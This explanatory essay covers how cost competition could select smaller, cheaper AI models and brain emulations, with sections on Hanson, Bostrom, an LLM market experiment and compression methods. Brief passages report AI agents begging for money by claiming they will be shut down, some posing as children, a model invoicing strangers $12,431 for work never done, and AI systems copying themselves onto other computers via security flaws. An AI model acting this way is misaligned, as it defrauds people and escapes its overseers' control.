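# Competition on computing cost and the selection of smaller, faster and cheaper artificial minds

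## Copyable workers, cost per task and the ways to shrink a model

A copyable worker is a mind that runs as software and that its owner can duplicate at little cost. The term covers artificial intelligence models, which already exist, and emulations of human brains, or ems, which so far do not. An em would be a computer model of a particular person's brain and would behave as that person does. Later copies start with the skills of the first, so they need only hardware, energy and memory while they work. The price of these is the worker's running cost. Competition on computing cost is the rivalry between such workers, and between their owners, to do a given job with less computing.

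Since the 1990s economists, philosophers and computer scientists have debated what this rivalry would do to minds over time. Small, fast and specialised minds might crowd out large and versatile ones, and some abilities and motives might disappear. The debate about ems rests on argument alone, but researchers can measure part of the answer for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers already make cheaper versions of these models, and anyone with access to both the original and the cheaper version can compare them.

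### Why a cheaper copy displaces a dearer one

Suppose that two AI workers, A and B, review contracts equally well. A costs $4 per contract to run, B costs $2, and clients pay $10. If B were a person, B could review only so many contracts and would leave the rest of the market to workers like A. But B can be copied. As long as clients pay more than $2 per contract, each extra copy makes a profit, so anyone who has B has a reason to run more copies. Supply grows and the price falls. Once the price drops below $4, A loses money on every contract and its owners switch it off, even though it works as well as B.

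A shortage of computers does not help A compete with B, because it raises the running cost of both workers by the same proportion. If a machine completes one contract an hour when it runs A and two when it runs B, and each contract pays $10, then A's owner can afford at most $10 for an hour on the machine. B's owner can afford $20, and so gets the machine.

Ownership matters more. If a single firm holds B and lets nobody else copy it, the firm can charge $3.99 and keep the difference. A still disappears from the market, but clients get little of the saving. A lower running cost is enough for B to displace A, but the price will fall close to that cost only if several owners of B, or of something equally cheap, compete.

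In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out the argument for ems, which he then called uploads. In his example, an em who practises contract law is offered money for a copy of herself. She might reasonably agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it began in debt for its own hardware. Many ems would refuse, but those who accepted would keep making copies until the expected wage for contract law fell to about the least that any capable lawyer would accept. A few such ems would be enough to cause this, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. Most of the earlier lawyers would lose their place even as the total number of lawyers rose, and copies of one person would make up a large share of the profession. Hanson also argued that the same selection would change which values the population holds.

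In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) measured the wages of ems, or brain emulations, per product rather than per hour, so the computing cost of each task matters. An em who needs half the hardware for the same task can accept half the fee and live no worse. Speed alone gives no such advantage, because Hanson assumed that an em's hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from about a million times slower than human pace to about a million times faster. An em at double speed would then cost twice as much per hour but finish in half the time, so the cost per task would be the same.

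The lowest possible wage for an em is the rent of its hardware plus whatever else the em insists on having. Hanson estimated that once ems from 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs, and engineers have some 1,000 useful adjustments to apply to them, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. This estimate applies economic theory to a technology that nobody has built. Today's language models do not negotiate wages, so the lowest possible price of their work is their running cost alone.

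The 1994 essay also lists factors that could slow this process. Copies of one mind think alike, which would be a disadvantage in creative trades, though Hanson thought standardised workers might even do better in contract law because they could share a reputation. Newcomers take time to learn a job from the people around them. Somebody also has to recover the cost of training the first copy, so the price of the copies' labour may stay well above the cost of running them, as it does with software.

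The most important condition is that A and B do the job *equally well*. If a cheaper worker fails more often, its buyer also pays for the failed tries and for checking. The right measure for choosing between two workers is therefore the cost per accepted result, which is the expected total cost of getting one result good enough to use. By that measure, a large and expensive mind can be the cheaper one.

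### Who does the selecting

When B replaces A, this is a case of selection, the process by which variants that do better under some test spread and displace others, whether or not anyone intends it. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, their type affects how many successors they leave, and successors resemble their parents in this respect. Anything that meets these conditions will evolve, however the resemblance passes from parent to offspring. Lewontin counted cultural inheritance as well as genes.

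Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, then after ten hours the first has doubled 30 times and the second 20 times. If they started in equal numbers, the faster strain now outnumbers the slower by about a thousand to one, without having taken anything from it. A cheap AI model could likewise come to do nearly all the world's artificial thinking while the expensive models kept all their customers.

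Copyable workers easily meet the conditions for selection. Models differ in size, training and instructions, a copied file is identical to its source, and operators run many more instances of some models than of others. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created these conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all using Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. Agents started with 1,000 units of money. Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and every token (a word or a piece of one) that an agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent ran out of money, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

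The agents knew none of these rules and had no memory of earlier rounds, but their average token use still fell from 309 to 160 per problem, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Late prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of ten repetitions, the whole final population descended from one founder. When the researchers removed agents at random as a control, the answers became, if anything, longer and more accurate, so the rewording cannot explain the collapse.

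Agents in this market were paid even for wrong answers, which limits what can be concluded from it. In a second market, where tokens were free and a mistake cost 500 units, accuracy rose to 94% and token use to 443. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test the case closest to ordinary commerce, in which the buyer pays for computing and also rejects bad work. Their cost-driven population also did not support itself. The average agent earned 100 units a round and spent 160, and the population lasted because the experimenters gave each newcomer 1,000 units.

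That subsidy separates two ways that selection on cost can work. In one, each agent has to earn what it spends, and those that fail stop running. In the other, developers and customers choose which model to run and pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the break-even condition for an agent that lives on its own income, which is that expected revenue over some period has to cover the cost of the model's own computing, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. A LessWrong forum post, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, describes a hypothetical next stage in which an agent that has learned to use fewer tokens bids below the usual rate, wins more jobs and passes the low-bid strategy on to its copies, while another agent takes on jobs too hard for it and goes broke.

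Some agents already try to pay for their own computing. One hosting service's page, *Autonomous AI Agents*, offers agents with a crypto wallet that pay for their computing until they earn revenue or run out of money. Tangermann's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (September 2026) reported a wave of agents asking people for $20 and writing that they would otherwise be shut down, some of them while posing as children. Attempts to earn money by working have gone badly so far. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven frontier models each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had used about $2,800 of computing, spent $360 on purchases and earned nothing. One had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it never did. In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one model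 ran an existing phone app for 24 hours, brought in no new revenue and lost $447. Few human businesses would turn a profit in three days, so these trials are weak evidence of what an agent could earn given more time. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, but they judge the evidence for lasting self-support to be limited and note that today's agents typically run on resources from a human operator.

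Selection by developers and customers is therefore the kind that operates today. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, compares it to the domestication of animals: it satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but it is directed by people who can look ahead and breed for what they want. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the test and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The two groups disagree about how close ecosystem selection is.

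Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that AI has only ever been under domestication. He counts the thousands of users who choose among open models as breeders, like the medieval farmers who produced local crop varieties without a central plan. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that AI systems have already replicated without an explicit prompt to do so, and have copied themselves onto other computers by exploiting security flaws. They grant that this is not yet evolution. The cost argument would also fit such systems poorly, since a program on a stolen computer has no computing bill, but small size would still help because a small model fits on more machines. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable line between domestication and evolution outside human control, which nobody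 has yet drawn.

An agent that lives on its earnings can keep an expensive trait only if the trait raises its income or cuts some other cost. When people choose which models to use, a trait can also survive because a buyer likes it, a law requires it or a developer refuses to ship a model without it.

### What a language model costs to run

A language model stores what it has learned in parameters, adjustable numbers also called weights, and writes its answer one token at a time. Most of the cost of an answer depends on how many parameters the model has, how many bits each one takes up, how many tokens the model reads and writes, and, often most of all, how much data the hardware has to move between memory and processor.

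Take a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Its weights fill 16 gigabytes. To produce one token the processor performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, which makes 16 billion. A chip capable of 100 trillion operations a second needs 0.16 milliseconds for that. But the weights have to reach the processor first. If the memory delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second, 16 gigabytes take 16 milliseconds, a hundred times as long as the arithmetic. In symbols, with N parameters of b bits each, F operations a second and a memory that delivers W bytes a second, the time per token is roughly the larger of two quantities:

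arithmetic time = 2N / F  
memory time = N × b / (8 × W)

With one user, the processor is idle most of the time. A 1,000-token answer occupies the chip for 16 seconds, which costs about 0.9 cents if the chip rents for $2 an hour.

Operators bring this down by serving many people together. One pass over the weights can yield the next token for 64 users, which cuts each user's share of the memory time to 0.25 milliseconds and of the rent to little more than a hundredth of a cent per answer. But each conversation needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far, and the chip has to read that cache again for each new token. A common design for a model of this size keeps about 130 kilobytes per token, so 64 conversations of 8,000 tokens each fill 67 gigabytes, four times as much as the weights. In long conversations, the cache therefore becomes the main expense,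 more than the size of the model.

The time and computation a task takes grow with the number of tokens. An answer twice as long takes at least twice as long to generate. Processing a prompt takes less time per token than generating an answer, because the model can process the whole prompt in one pass. Many of the largest models divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token, a design called mixture of experts. This reduces the arithmetic and some of the memory traffic, but the memory still has to hold every group.

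A worker like B could come from compression, which is any method that makes a trained model cheaper to run by making it smaller or less precise. For example, storing the 8 billion weights in 8 bits each instead of 16 halves the memory time, which accounts for nearly all the cost of serving a single user. A developer may therefore be able to undercut an old model without inventing a new one, provided that the answers stay as good.

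*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review of machine learning for physicists, describes three ways to compress a model: quantization, pruning and distillation. Physicists need compression because a network that picks out interesting collisions at a particle accelerator may have to do so in less than a microsecond. One reason to train a large network first and shrink it afterwards, according to the review, is that networks with far more parameters than the task needs tend to find good solutions more reliably. Cheap models are therefore often made from expensive ones, and a market full of small models may still need large ones to produce them.

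### Quantization

Quantization means storing each of a model's numbers with fewer bits. The developer lays a coarse grid over the range of the weights and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. For example, a model might have the four weights 0.62, −0.31, 0.08 and −0.90, and the developer might store each as a whole number from −3 to 3, seven values that fit into three bits. The weight with the largest absolute value, −0.90, should land on −3, so one step of the grid is 0.90 / 3 = 0.30. The computer divides each weight by 0.30, rounds the result, and stores the whole number. When it needs the weight again, it multiplies the stored number by 0.30.

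| Original weight | Divided by 0.30 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 2.07 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| −0.31 | −1.03 | −1 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.08 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| −0.90 | −3.00 | −3 | −0.90 | 0.00 |

Small errors in the weights can have a large effect, depending on the inputs they multiply. An artificial neuron multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. If the four inputs are 1, 1, 10 and 1, the original weights give 0.62 − 0.31 + 0.80 − 0.90 = 0.21, and the restored ones give 0.60 − 0.30 + 0 − 0.90 = −0.60. Nearly all of the difference comes from the weight closest to zero, because it is multiplied by the largest input.

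One extreme weight can also make the step too large for the other weights. If the fourth weight were −3.00, the step would be 1.00, the first weight would round to 1, and the second and third would round to 0. Engineers therefore divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own step. With 64 weights to a group and 16 bits for each step, this adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

A developer can quantize a finished model, which takes little computing, or simulate the rounding during training so that the other weights adjust to compensate. The second method takes more computing but, as Lavie and colleagues note, can substantially reduce the drop in accuracy. Both methods reduce memory use and memory traffic. At 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4, and fetching its weights takes about a quarter of the time. The number of parameters and the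 number of operations per token stay the same, although some chips perform low-precision operations faster. The cache also stays the same size unless the developer quantizes it too.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes the weights, neurons or whole layers that seem to matter least. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero first, which among the same four weights means 0.08. With the inputs 1, 1, 10 and 1, however, deleting 0.08 changes the neuron's output by 0.80, from 0.21 to −0.59. Deleting −0.31, which is almost four times as far from zero, changes the output by only 0.31, from 0.21 to 0.52.

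A better test therefore measures how removing a part affects the model's outputs. The developer runs a sample of text through the model, records what each neuron or layer contributes, and removes the parts whose absence changes the results least. The outcome depends on the sample. Weights that handle Welsh grammar will look idle on a sample of English text, so the procedure will delete them. Pruned models may for this reason lose abilities that developers forgot to test before they lose useless ones.

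How much pruning saves depends on whether it removes scattered weights or entire neurons and layers. Removing scattered weights saves relatively little, because the computer has to record which ones remain and ordinary chips gain little speed from skipping the zeros. If half of a model's 16-bit weights are removed and one extra bit per position marks which ones remain, storage falls from 16 bits per original weight to 9, but on many chips the arithmetic takes as long as before. Removing entire neurons or layers is less selective but saves more reliably. Cutting 8 of a model's 32 layers reduces the memory, arithmetic and cache needed for its layers by about a quarter on any hardware. Developers usually train the pruned model a little further so that the remaining parts can adjust.

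### Distillation

Distillation leaves the large model, the teacher, unchanged and trains a smaller one, the student, on its outputs. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and only three words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher (p) | Student before (q) | Student after some training |
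|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| bed | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each word one takes the teacher's probability, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the ratio between teacher and student, and adds up the results:

L = Σ p × ln(p / q)

For the untrained student this gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.25) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.25), or 0.236 − 0.045 − 0.092, which is about 0.099. After the training shown in the last column the loss is about 0.007, and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the student's raw score for each word, and the slope of the loss for each score is q − p. The slopes here are −0.20 for "sofa", +0.05 for "bed" and +0.15 for "roof", so the next step raises the score for "sofa" and lowers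 the other two, "roof" more than "bed".

Ordinary training on text gives the student less information. If the text happens to continue with "sofa", the loss depends only on the probability of "sofa", and nothing in the sentence shows the student that a bed is a likelier place than a roof. The teacher's probabilities provide that information at every word. Developers often soften them to make the unlikely words count for more. They do this by dividing the raw scores of both models by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At T = 2, the teacher's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Lavie and colleagues report that a student often learns better from such outputs than from scratch. If the teacher's owner sells only the finished text, without the probabilities, a developer can still train a student on that text, but each word provides less information.

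A distilled student model with 7 billion parameters needs a tenth of the weight memory and a tenth of the arithmetic per token of a teacher with 70 billion, and usually a smaller cache too. Creating the student takes a large amount of computation once, since the teacher has to process the training text and the student has to learn from it. The student starts with its own weights and learns only what the teacher's outputs on that text convey, whereas a quantized or pruned model keeps most of its parent's weights, including whatever they do in situations that nobody has examined.

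Developers often combine the methods. The 70-billion-parameter teacher takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, while its 7-billion-parameter student takes up 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, a fortieth as much, and fits on a good laptop. The order matters because each step changes the model that the next one works on. But none of the three methods reduces the number of tokens the model writes. If the student needs four times as many tokens to reach the same answer, or gets it right only on the fourth try, a tenfold saving per token shrinks to about 2.5-fold per correct answer.

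## Arguments about which mental capacities competition would remove

A quantized, pruned or distilled model still performs all its functions itself. A mind could cut its computing costs further by giving up some functions and hiring others to perform them when needed, as a small company hires an accountant. Philosophers and economists have argued for two decades over whether competition would push minds to do this and what would be left of them. They rely on theory alone and mostly discuss ems (emulated human minds), because a human mind has more capacities that people would care about losing.

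### The Mindless Outsourcers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes such a population, the Mindless Outsourcers. The scenario begins with ems who make many copies of themselves. As neuroscience advances, engineers become able to isolate single cognitive modules, such as the part of a mind that does arithmetic, and connect them to modules from other minds. The modules might need training before they could work together. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and therefore earns more, so the makers of modules have a reason to adopt standards. Several standards might coexist, with some modules only translating between them.

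Ems could buy mental functions on a market instead of maintaining their own. An em that does accounts once a month, for example, could buy an hour of arithmetic. It could then give up its language functions and have a professional module put its thoughts into words. Next it could leave personal decisions to a certified "executive-module" that scans its goals and manages its assets. Some ems would still keep most of their functions. Bostrom compared them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, and expected the more efficient buyers to outcompete them over time.

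Competition might eventually leave only single modules, vast colonies of modules, or things as complex as a human mind but built quite differently. Bostrom argued that none of these need be conscious. Corporations and states contain conscious people, yet few of us believe that a corporation itself feels pain. We also don't believe that a surgeon who cuts out an epileptic part of a brain has harmed that part. A society made up only of such things could be rich and technically brilliant while containing nobody whose welfare matters, and Bostrom called it "an uninhabited society". He had no objection to machines replacing biological humans, because he saw no basic moral difference between neurons and silicon, but he thought it would be a catastrophe if the machines that replaced them had no welfare that mattered.

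Bostrom raised this outcome as a possibility, not a prediction. He wanted to weaken what he called the Panglossian view, which holds that evolution has so far produced ever more complex and valuable minds and will probably continue to do so. The scenario only has to be a realistic possibility to weaken that view. Forecasting it is much harder to justify because every step would have to happen. The market in modules would not form if engineers could not isolate them or if they could not work with unfamiliar modules.

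Bostrom conceded that the most efficient grouping of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. A mathematics module, for example, might work well only if its makers tailor it to a particular language module, and both to a particular executive module. Standards would then be nearly useless. But he saw no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best arrangement only within the limits of biological brains, which nobody can copy and which communicate slowly, through speech. Without those limits, a different arrangement may be best, leaving no niche for human-like minds.

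### Hanson's case for whole minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that engineers would be unable to isolate the modules for a long time, because they could make an em without understanding how its mind works. A programmer can run an old program on a new computer by writing an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, without understanding the program. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said that engineers would emulate brains in the same way. They would need cheap computers, detailed scans and a model of how each type of brain cell handles signals, but they would not need to know how billions of cells together produce a sentence. Without that knowledge, they could copy the mind but would have little ability to redesign it.

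Hanson therefore assumed that a limited set of adjustments would be useful, which might include enlarging or shrinking particular brain regions, but that reorganising the whole brain would not. On this assumption, ems are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely, though their inclinations may weaken. He expected the most entrenched features to last longest, such as those that support social interaction, those that embody shared standards and those that humans share with most mammals.

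A partial mind, or "partial", is a working fragment of an emulated mind. If engineers learned to split off partials that were useful by themselves, Hanson's assumption would fail, and whole emulations would have to compete with their own parts. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that emulations would look for ways to take emulated minds apart and modify them, and would have more success than humans would have had without emulations.

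Bostrom and Hanson therefore disagree mainly about when minds will be split into separate parts, and the delay Hanson expects may be short. He judged from the length of earlier economic eras that the age of em would last only a year or two. But he also expected a typical em to run a thousand times faster than a person, so em neuroscientists would have a thousand subjective years to study their brains in a single calendar year. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Hanson's book on the blog Bayesian Investor, considered the assumption that human-level intelligence will stay hard to understand among the least certain in the book.

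Hanson's second argument does not depend on brains remaining opaque. If the software of the human brain ran on the same hardware as all other software, which kind did better would depend on quality. Many people expect the human kind to lose because it is biased, forgetful, and hard to scale up or modify. Hanson replied in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* that these complaints apply just as well to the software people write today. In August 2017 he asked his Twitter followers about such a contest, and only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds. Most of those who expected it to lose thought that entirely new kinds of software would appear and win.

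Hanson's informal poll of his followers provides little evidence about the distant future, and he used it only to find out why people believed what they did. He argued that a new kind of software starts at a disadvantage because nobody has yet spent decades improving it or building other systems to suit it, whereas language, firms, law and government already suit human minds. Human-like software could therefore keep a share of the work even if other software was better designed.

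The size of that share may depend on which technology arrives first. Overcoming Bias compares the situation to that of a Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. The engineer should hope that Microsoft stays dominant, because its successors will keep code that fits their systems, while rivals will start afresh. Similarly, if ems take over most jobs before other software can, designers will keep building systems for trade, politics and war around human-like minds through more doublings of the economy. A reader challenged this in a comment under the post by asking what lasting influence horses had on transport, as a stage between walking and the car.

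Language models, which became useful only after Hanson wrote, also weaken this argument. They fit human institutions quite well, although nobody scanned a brain to make them. They learned from text that people wrote for each other, and they take instructions in ordinary language. Existing institutions may thus favour workers that can deal with people and paperwork, but competition could still remove the other capacities of a human mind.

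### When buying a function costs more than keeping it

Most of this disagreement depends on separability, which is how far a mind can lose one function, or buy it from outside, without damage to the others. A market in modules can open if separability is high, but if it is low, a mind that sells its language module may no longer be able to plan.

Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki debated this on a mailing list, in *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016). Smigrodzki argued that brains are modular. He cited devices that use a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing to move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum, the spinal cord and several other structures that normally help control movement. If such crude equipment can replace large pieces of the nervous system, he argued, engineers with access to every cell of an em should be able to do much more. Hanson replied that nobody knows whether brains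 are any more modular than ordinary software. He asked readers to imagine extracting one general financial system from dozens of decades-old financial programs that survive only as machine code. Programmers find such work very hard, and one successful bypass did not persuade him that brains would be easier.

The limb is a favourable case for Smigrodzki, because the brain sends relatively few signals to it and anyone can see whether it moved. Language and decision-making are harder to separate because they exchange information with nearly everything else in the mind. But outsourcing can begin before every function is separable. Arithmetic is easy to detach, and language models already pass sums to a calculator program. Large models also pass routine steps to smaller ones.

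A function that engineers can detach may still be cheaper to keep, for a reason that economists use to explain why firms exist. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, observed that resources in a market move to wherever the price is higher, while resources inside a firm move because a manager gives an order. Dourado, in a summary also called *The Nature of the Firm*, explains Coase's view that firms exist because using the market has costs of its own, called transaction costs. The buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract that plans for every contingency and leaves the seller no room for opportunism. An entrepreneur who starts a firm is betting that giving orders will cost less. Bostrom cited Coase's article in a footnote as background for the Outsourcers but did not apply it to them.

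For a mind, transaction costs would include describing the problem to the outside module, sending it whatever background it needs and checking the answer. Suppose an em uses some function n times an hour. Holding its own module in memory costs H per hour, and each use costs c. An outside seller charges p per use, and each purchase adds a transaction cost t. Then

cost of keeping = H + n × c  
cost of buying = n × (p + t)

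For example, holding the module might cost an em 12 cents an hour plus 0.1 cents per use, while a more efficient seller charges 0.05 cents per use. If the function is arithmetic, the question is short and the answer is easy to check, so t might be another 0.05 cents. Buying then costs 0.1 cents per sum, the same as using the em's own module, but avoids the hourly charge, so the em should always buy.

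If the function is language, the outside module needs much of the em's information about the subject and the listener, and the em has to read the result to check that it expresses what the em meant. Suppose t is 0.65 cents. Ten uses an hour then cost 13 cents with the em's own module and 7 cents from the seller. At thirty uses an hour, the em's own module is cheaper, at 15 cents compared with 21. The two options cost the same at 20 uses an hour, and anyone in conversation will pass 20 uses within a few minutes.

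These prices are invented, but the pattern holds for others. Cost pressure first removes functions that a mind seldom uses and can easily specify, and leaves those that it uses constantly and that draw on everything else it knows. This gives some support to Bostrom's concession, because the functions that are most expensive to buy also make up most of what we would recognise as a mind. But t is not fixed. Standards and fast connections both lower it, which is why the Outsourcers scenario requires both.

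Unlike Coase's firms, an em could also install a copy of the seller's language module and run it on its own hardware instead of buying each sentence separately. The em would lose its own way of speaking but could still speak. If most ems did this, they would become more alike without losing mental capacities. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) included a similar loss. Minds that outsource much of their thinking become less distinct as individuals, according to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of that part of the book.

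### From "not needed" to "removed"

Even if a capacity adds nothing to a worker's output, competition removes it only if losing it saves resources. Writing on Bayesian Investor in 2017, McCluskey considered the capacity to value fun. Storing the instructions for it would probably take a tiny fraction of the resources needed to run an intelligent mind. But he warned that people tend to underestimate how tiny disadvantages can add up over many rounds of copying, as they would while a population spread across galaxies.

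Whether competition removes a capacity depends heavily on the number of rounds of copying. Suppose minds without the capacity make 0.1% more copies per round. After 1,000 rounds their numbers have grown 2.7 times as much as those of minds that kept it, and after 10,000 rounds about 22,000 times as much. But a population that doubles each round needs only 166 rounds to grow from a single mind to 10<sup>50</sup>, by which point the advantage is just 18%. A burst of growth would therefore leave in place a capacity that takes very little computation. The capacity is at greater risk in the long period afterwards, when the population has stopped growing and new copies keep replacing old ones.

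Developers who edit minds deliberately could act much faster. Finding a capacity, removing it and testing what remains costs money, but the edit then lowers the cost of running every copy. If the work costs $1 million and saves 0.1% of a running cost of $1 an hour, it pays for itself after a billion hours of use, which a million copies accumulate in six weeks. A reader commenting on another of Hanson's Overcoming Bias posts, *Alexander on Age of Em*, described the incentive for larger savings. Researchers who cut the processing power an em needs by 10% and licensed the improvement for 5% of wages would earn that share of a whole industry's pay until someone found a better em. So when workers can be copied, few capacities would cost too little to be worth removing, provided they can be removed separately.

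Many mental capacities may not be separable from productive work. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander expected that even the simplest adjustments would let employers strip ems down. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he imagined ems on a permanent, perfectly targeted stimulant who were neurologically unable to let their minds drift from the job. Hanson replied that such traits do more for output than they seem to. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain does not appear to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind neglects the current task but finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help form and maintain those relationships. Since all these traits once helped our ancestors compete, he thought repairing and repurposing them made more sense than discarding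 them.

Hanson's argument is strongest for the minds we have now, and he limited it to the early em era. A trait entangled with a useful one is safe until somebody finds a way to get the benefit without it. Employers may not need to redesign the mind for that. Competition can leave a capacity intact and still remove nearly all opportunity to use it. Slate Star Codex describes a surgeon em who sleeps for one night, after which the hospital saves a copy. Each time the working surgeon gets tired, the hospital deletes it and starts the rested copy again. Every copy still has the need for sleep and whatever depends on sleep, but hardly any of them ever sleep.

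Bayesian Investor also distinguishes between losing something valuable in one step and losing it in millions of small ones. If it would all disappear in a single identifiable step, people who cared about it could refuse to take that step. A gradual loss is harder to resist, because someone who could double everything else they valued by giving up a millionth of this one thing would probably agree, and would have the same reason to agree the next time. Outsourcing can work this way, as someone who now lets a device navigate may later let an AI write. McCluskey took a little comfort from the last step, which is again a single one that people would have little self-interested reason to take.

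Minds that keep a capacity requiring a lot of computation might also become an ever smaller fraction of the population without falling in number, like the slower bacteria in Lewontin's broth. Bostrom regarded this as a disaster even if such minds never died out, because minds without the capacity would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

### What might grow back

In his 2014 Slate Star Codex essay *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, Alexander had already considered what could follow if competition ran its full course. The title comes from a line in *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom compared a brilliant society without any conscious members to "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander was more confident than Bostrom that minds would lose much of what we value. He thought that brutal competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, must remove everything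 that is not maximally productive, including love, art and hobbies.

In the most extreme version of the argument, the surviving agents are tiny and fast and act almost entirely on reflex. Any agent that passes up a profit on principle soon disappears, so the laws of economics determine how the rest behave. To an outsider, a region of space full of such agents would look more like matter obeying unfamiliar physical laws than like a society. Different kinds of agents would occupy different places, as microbes do, and their activity might form cycles and eddies.

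Alexander then compared the economy to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Some patterns in the grid copy themselves, although each cell only follows the rules. He suggested that economic activity might also produce self-copying patterns without any agent noticing. These could mutate, compete and, over a very long time, evolve into new minds, to which the economy would be what physics is to us. The economy as a whole might also become something like an organism, just as an ant colony is more like an organism than a single ant is.

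Alexander called the later part of the essay "total crackpottery", and he gave no reason to think that trade between agents would produce such patterns, let alone minds. But the idea is consistent with how selection works, because competition between agents cannot eliminate a pattern that consists entirely of their profitable actions. If the pattern changed the agents' actions in ways that reduced their profits, competition would select against it. Any new minds could therefore persist only if they didn't reduce the agents' profits, and they wouldn't restore the minds that had disappeared.

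A stripped-down economy also needs customers. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagined a steel company and a mining-robot company that sell only to each other and could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. He doubted that this would happen except by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to fund a closed loop. If he is right, conscious owners and customers could remain even where the workers had lost everything that made their lives worth living.

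### Whether competition would remove consciousness

A mind is conscious if there is something it is like to be that mind, for example if it feels pain rather than merely registering damage. Whether competition would remove consciousness depends on what consciousness does for a mind.

One view is that artificial minds could do without consciousness. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* raises the possibility that artificial minds will lack consciousness in the long run if it is not the most effective way for them to earn wages. The philosopher David Pearce is more definite, at least about pleasure and pain. He writes on his website, HedWeb, that the rise of "zombie AI" shows that more sophisticated signalling systems than pleasure and pain exist. Pearce wants to use such systems to abolish suffering, but a developer could use the same claim to justify cutting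 costs. The claim assumes that today's AI systems feel nothing, which many people believe but nobody has proved.

On the opposite view, consciousness comes with certain useful functions and can't be removed while they remain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the attempt to removing a person's health while leaving every bodily function and power intact. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, reached a related conclusion by imagining that surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same work, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the person went on sincerely reporting vivid experiences. Chalmers found it more plausible that consciousness would remain, in which case a faithful em would be conscious too.

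If Dennett or Chalmers is right, no employer could save money by switching off an em's consciousness and keeping everything else. But this does not rule out the Mindless Outsourcers, because Chalmers's argument concerns systems with the same internal organisation as a brain, and customers pay only for results. A pocket calculator gives the same sums as a person but works quite differently. Similarly, a cheaper design could match an em's output without the functions that consciousness comes with, and competition would then remove those functions and consciousness with them.

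The cost of buying functions therefore also matters here. If consciousness depends on the constant exchange of information between memory, perception, language and planning, it depends on what would be most expensive for a mind to outsource, and it could last as long as whole minds do. If it depends on something narrower, such as the signals of a body that ems no longer have, it would be much more likely to be lost. Hanson has avoided the philosophical question. In a 2016 reply to a critic on Econlib, he explained that he called ems people because a book that kept avoiding the word would be unreadable. He doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early em era, but a worker that thinks does not necessarily feel anything.

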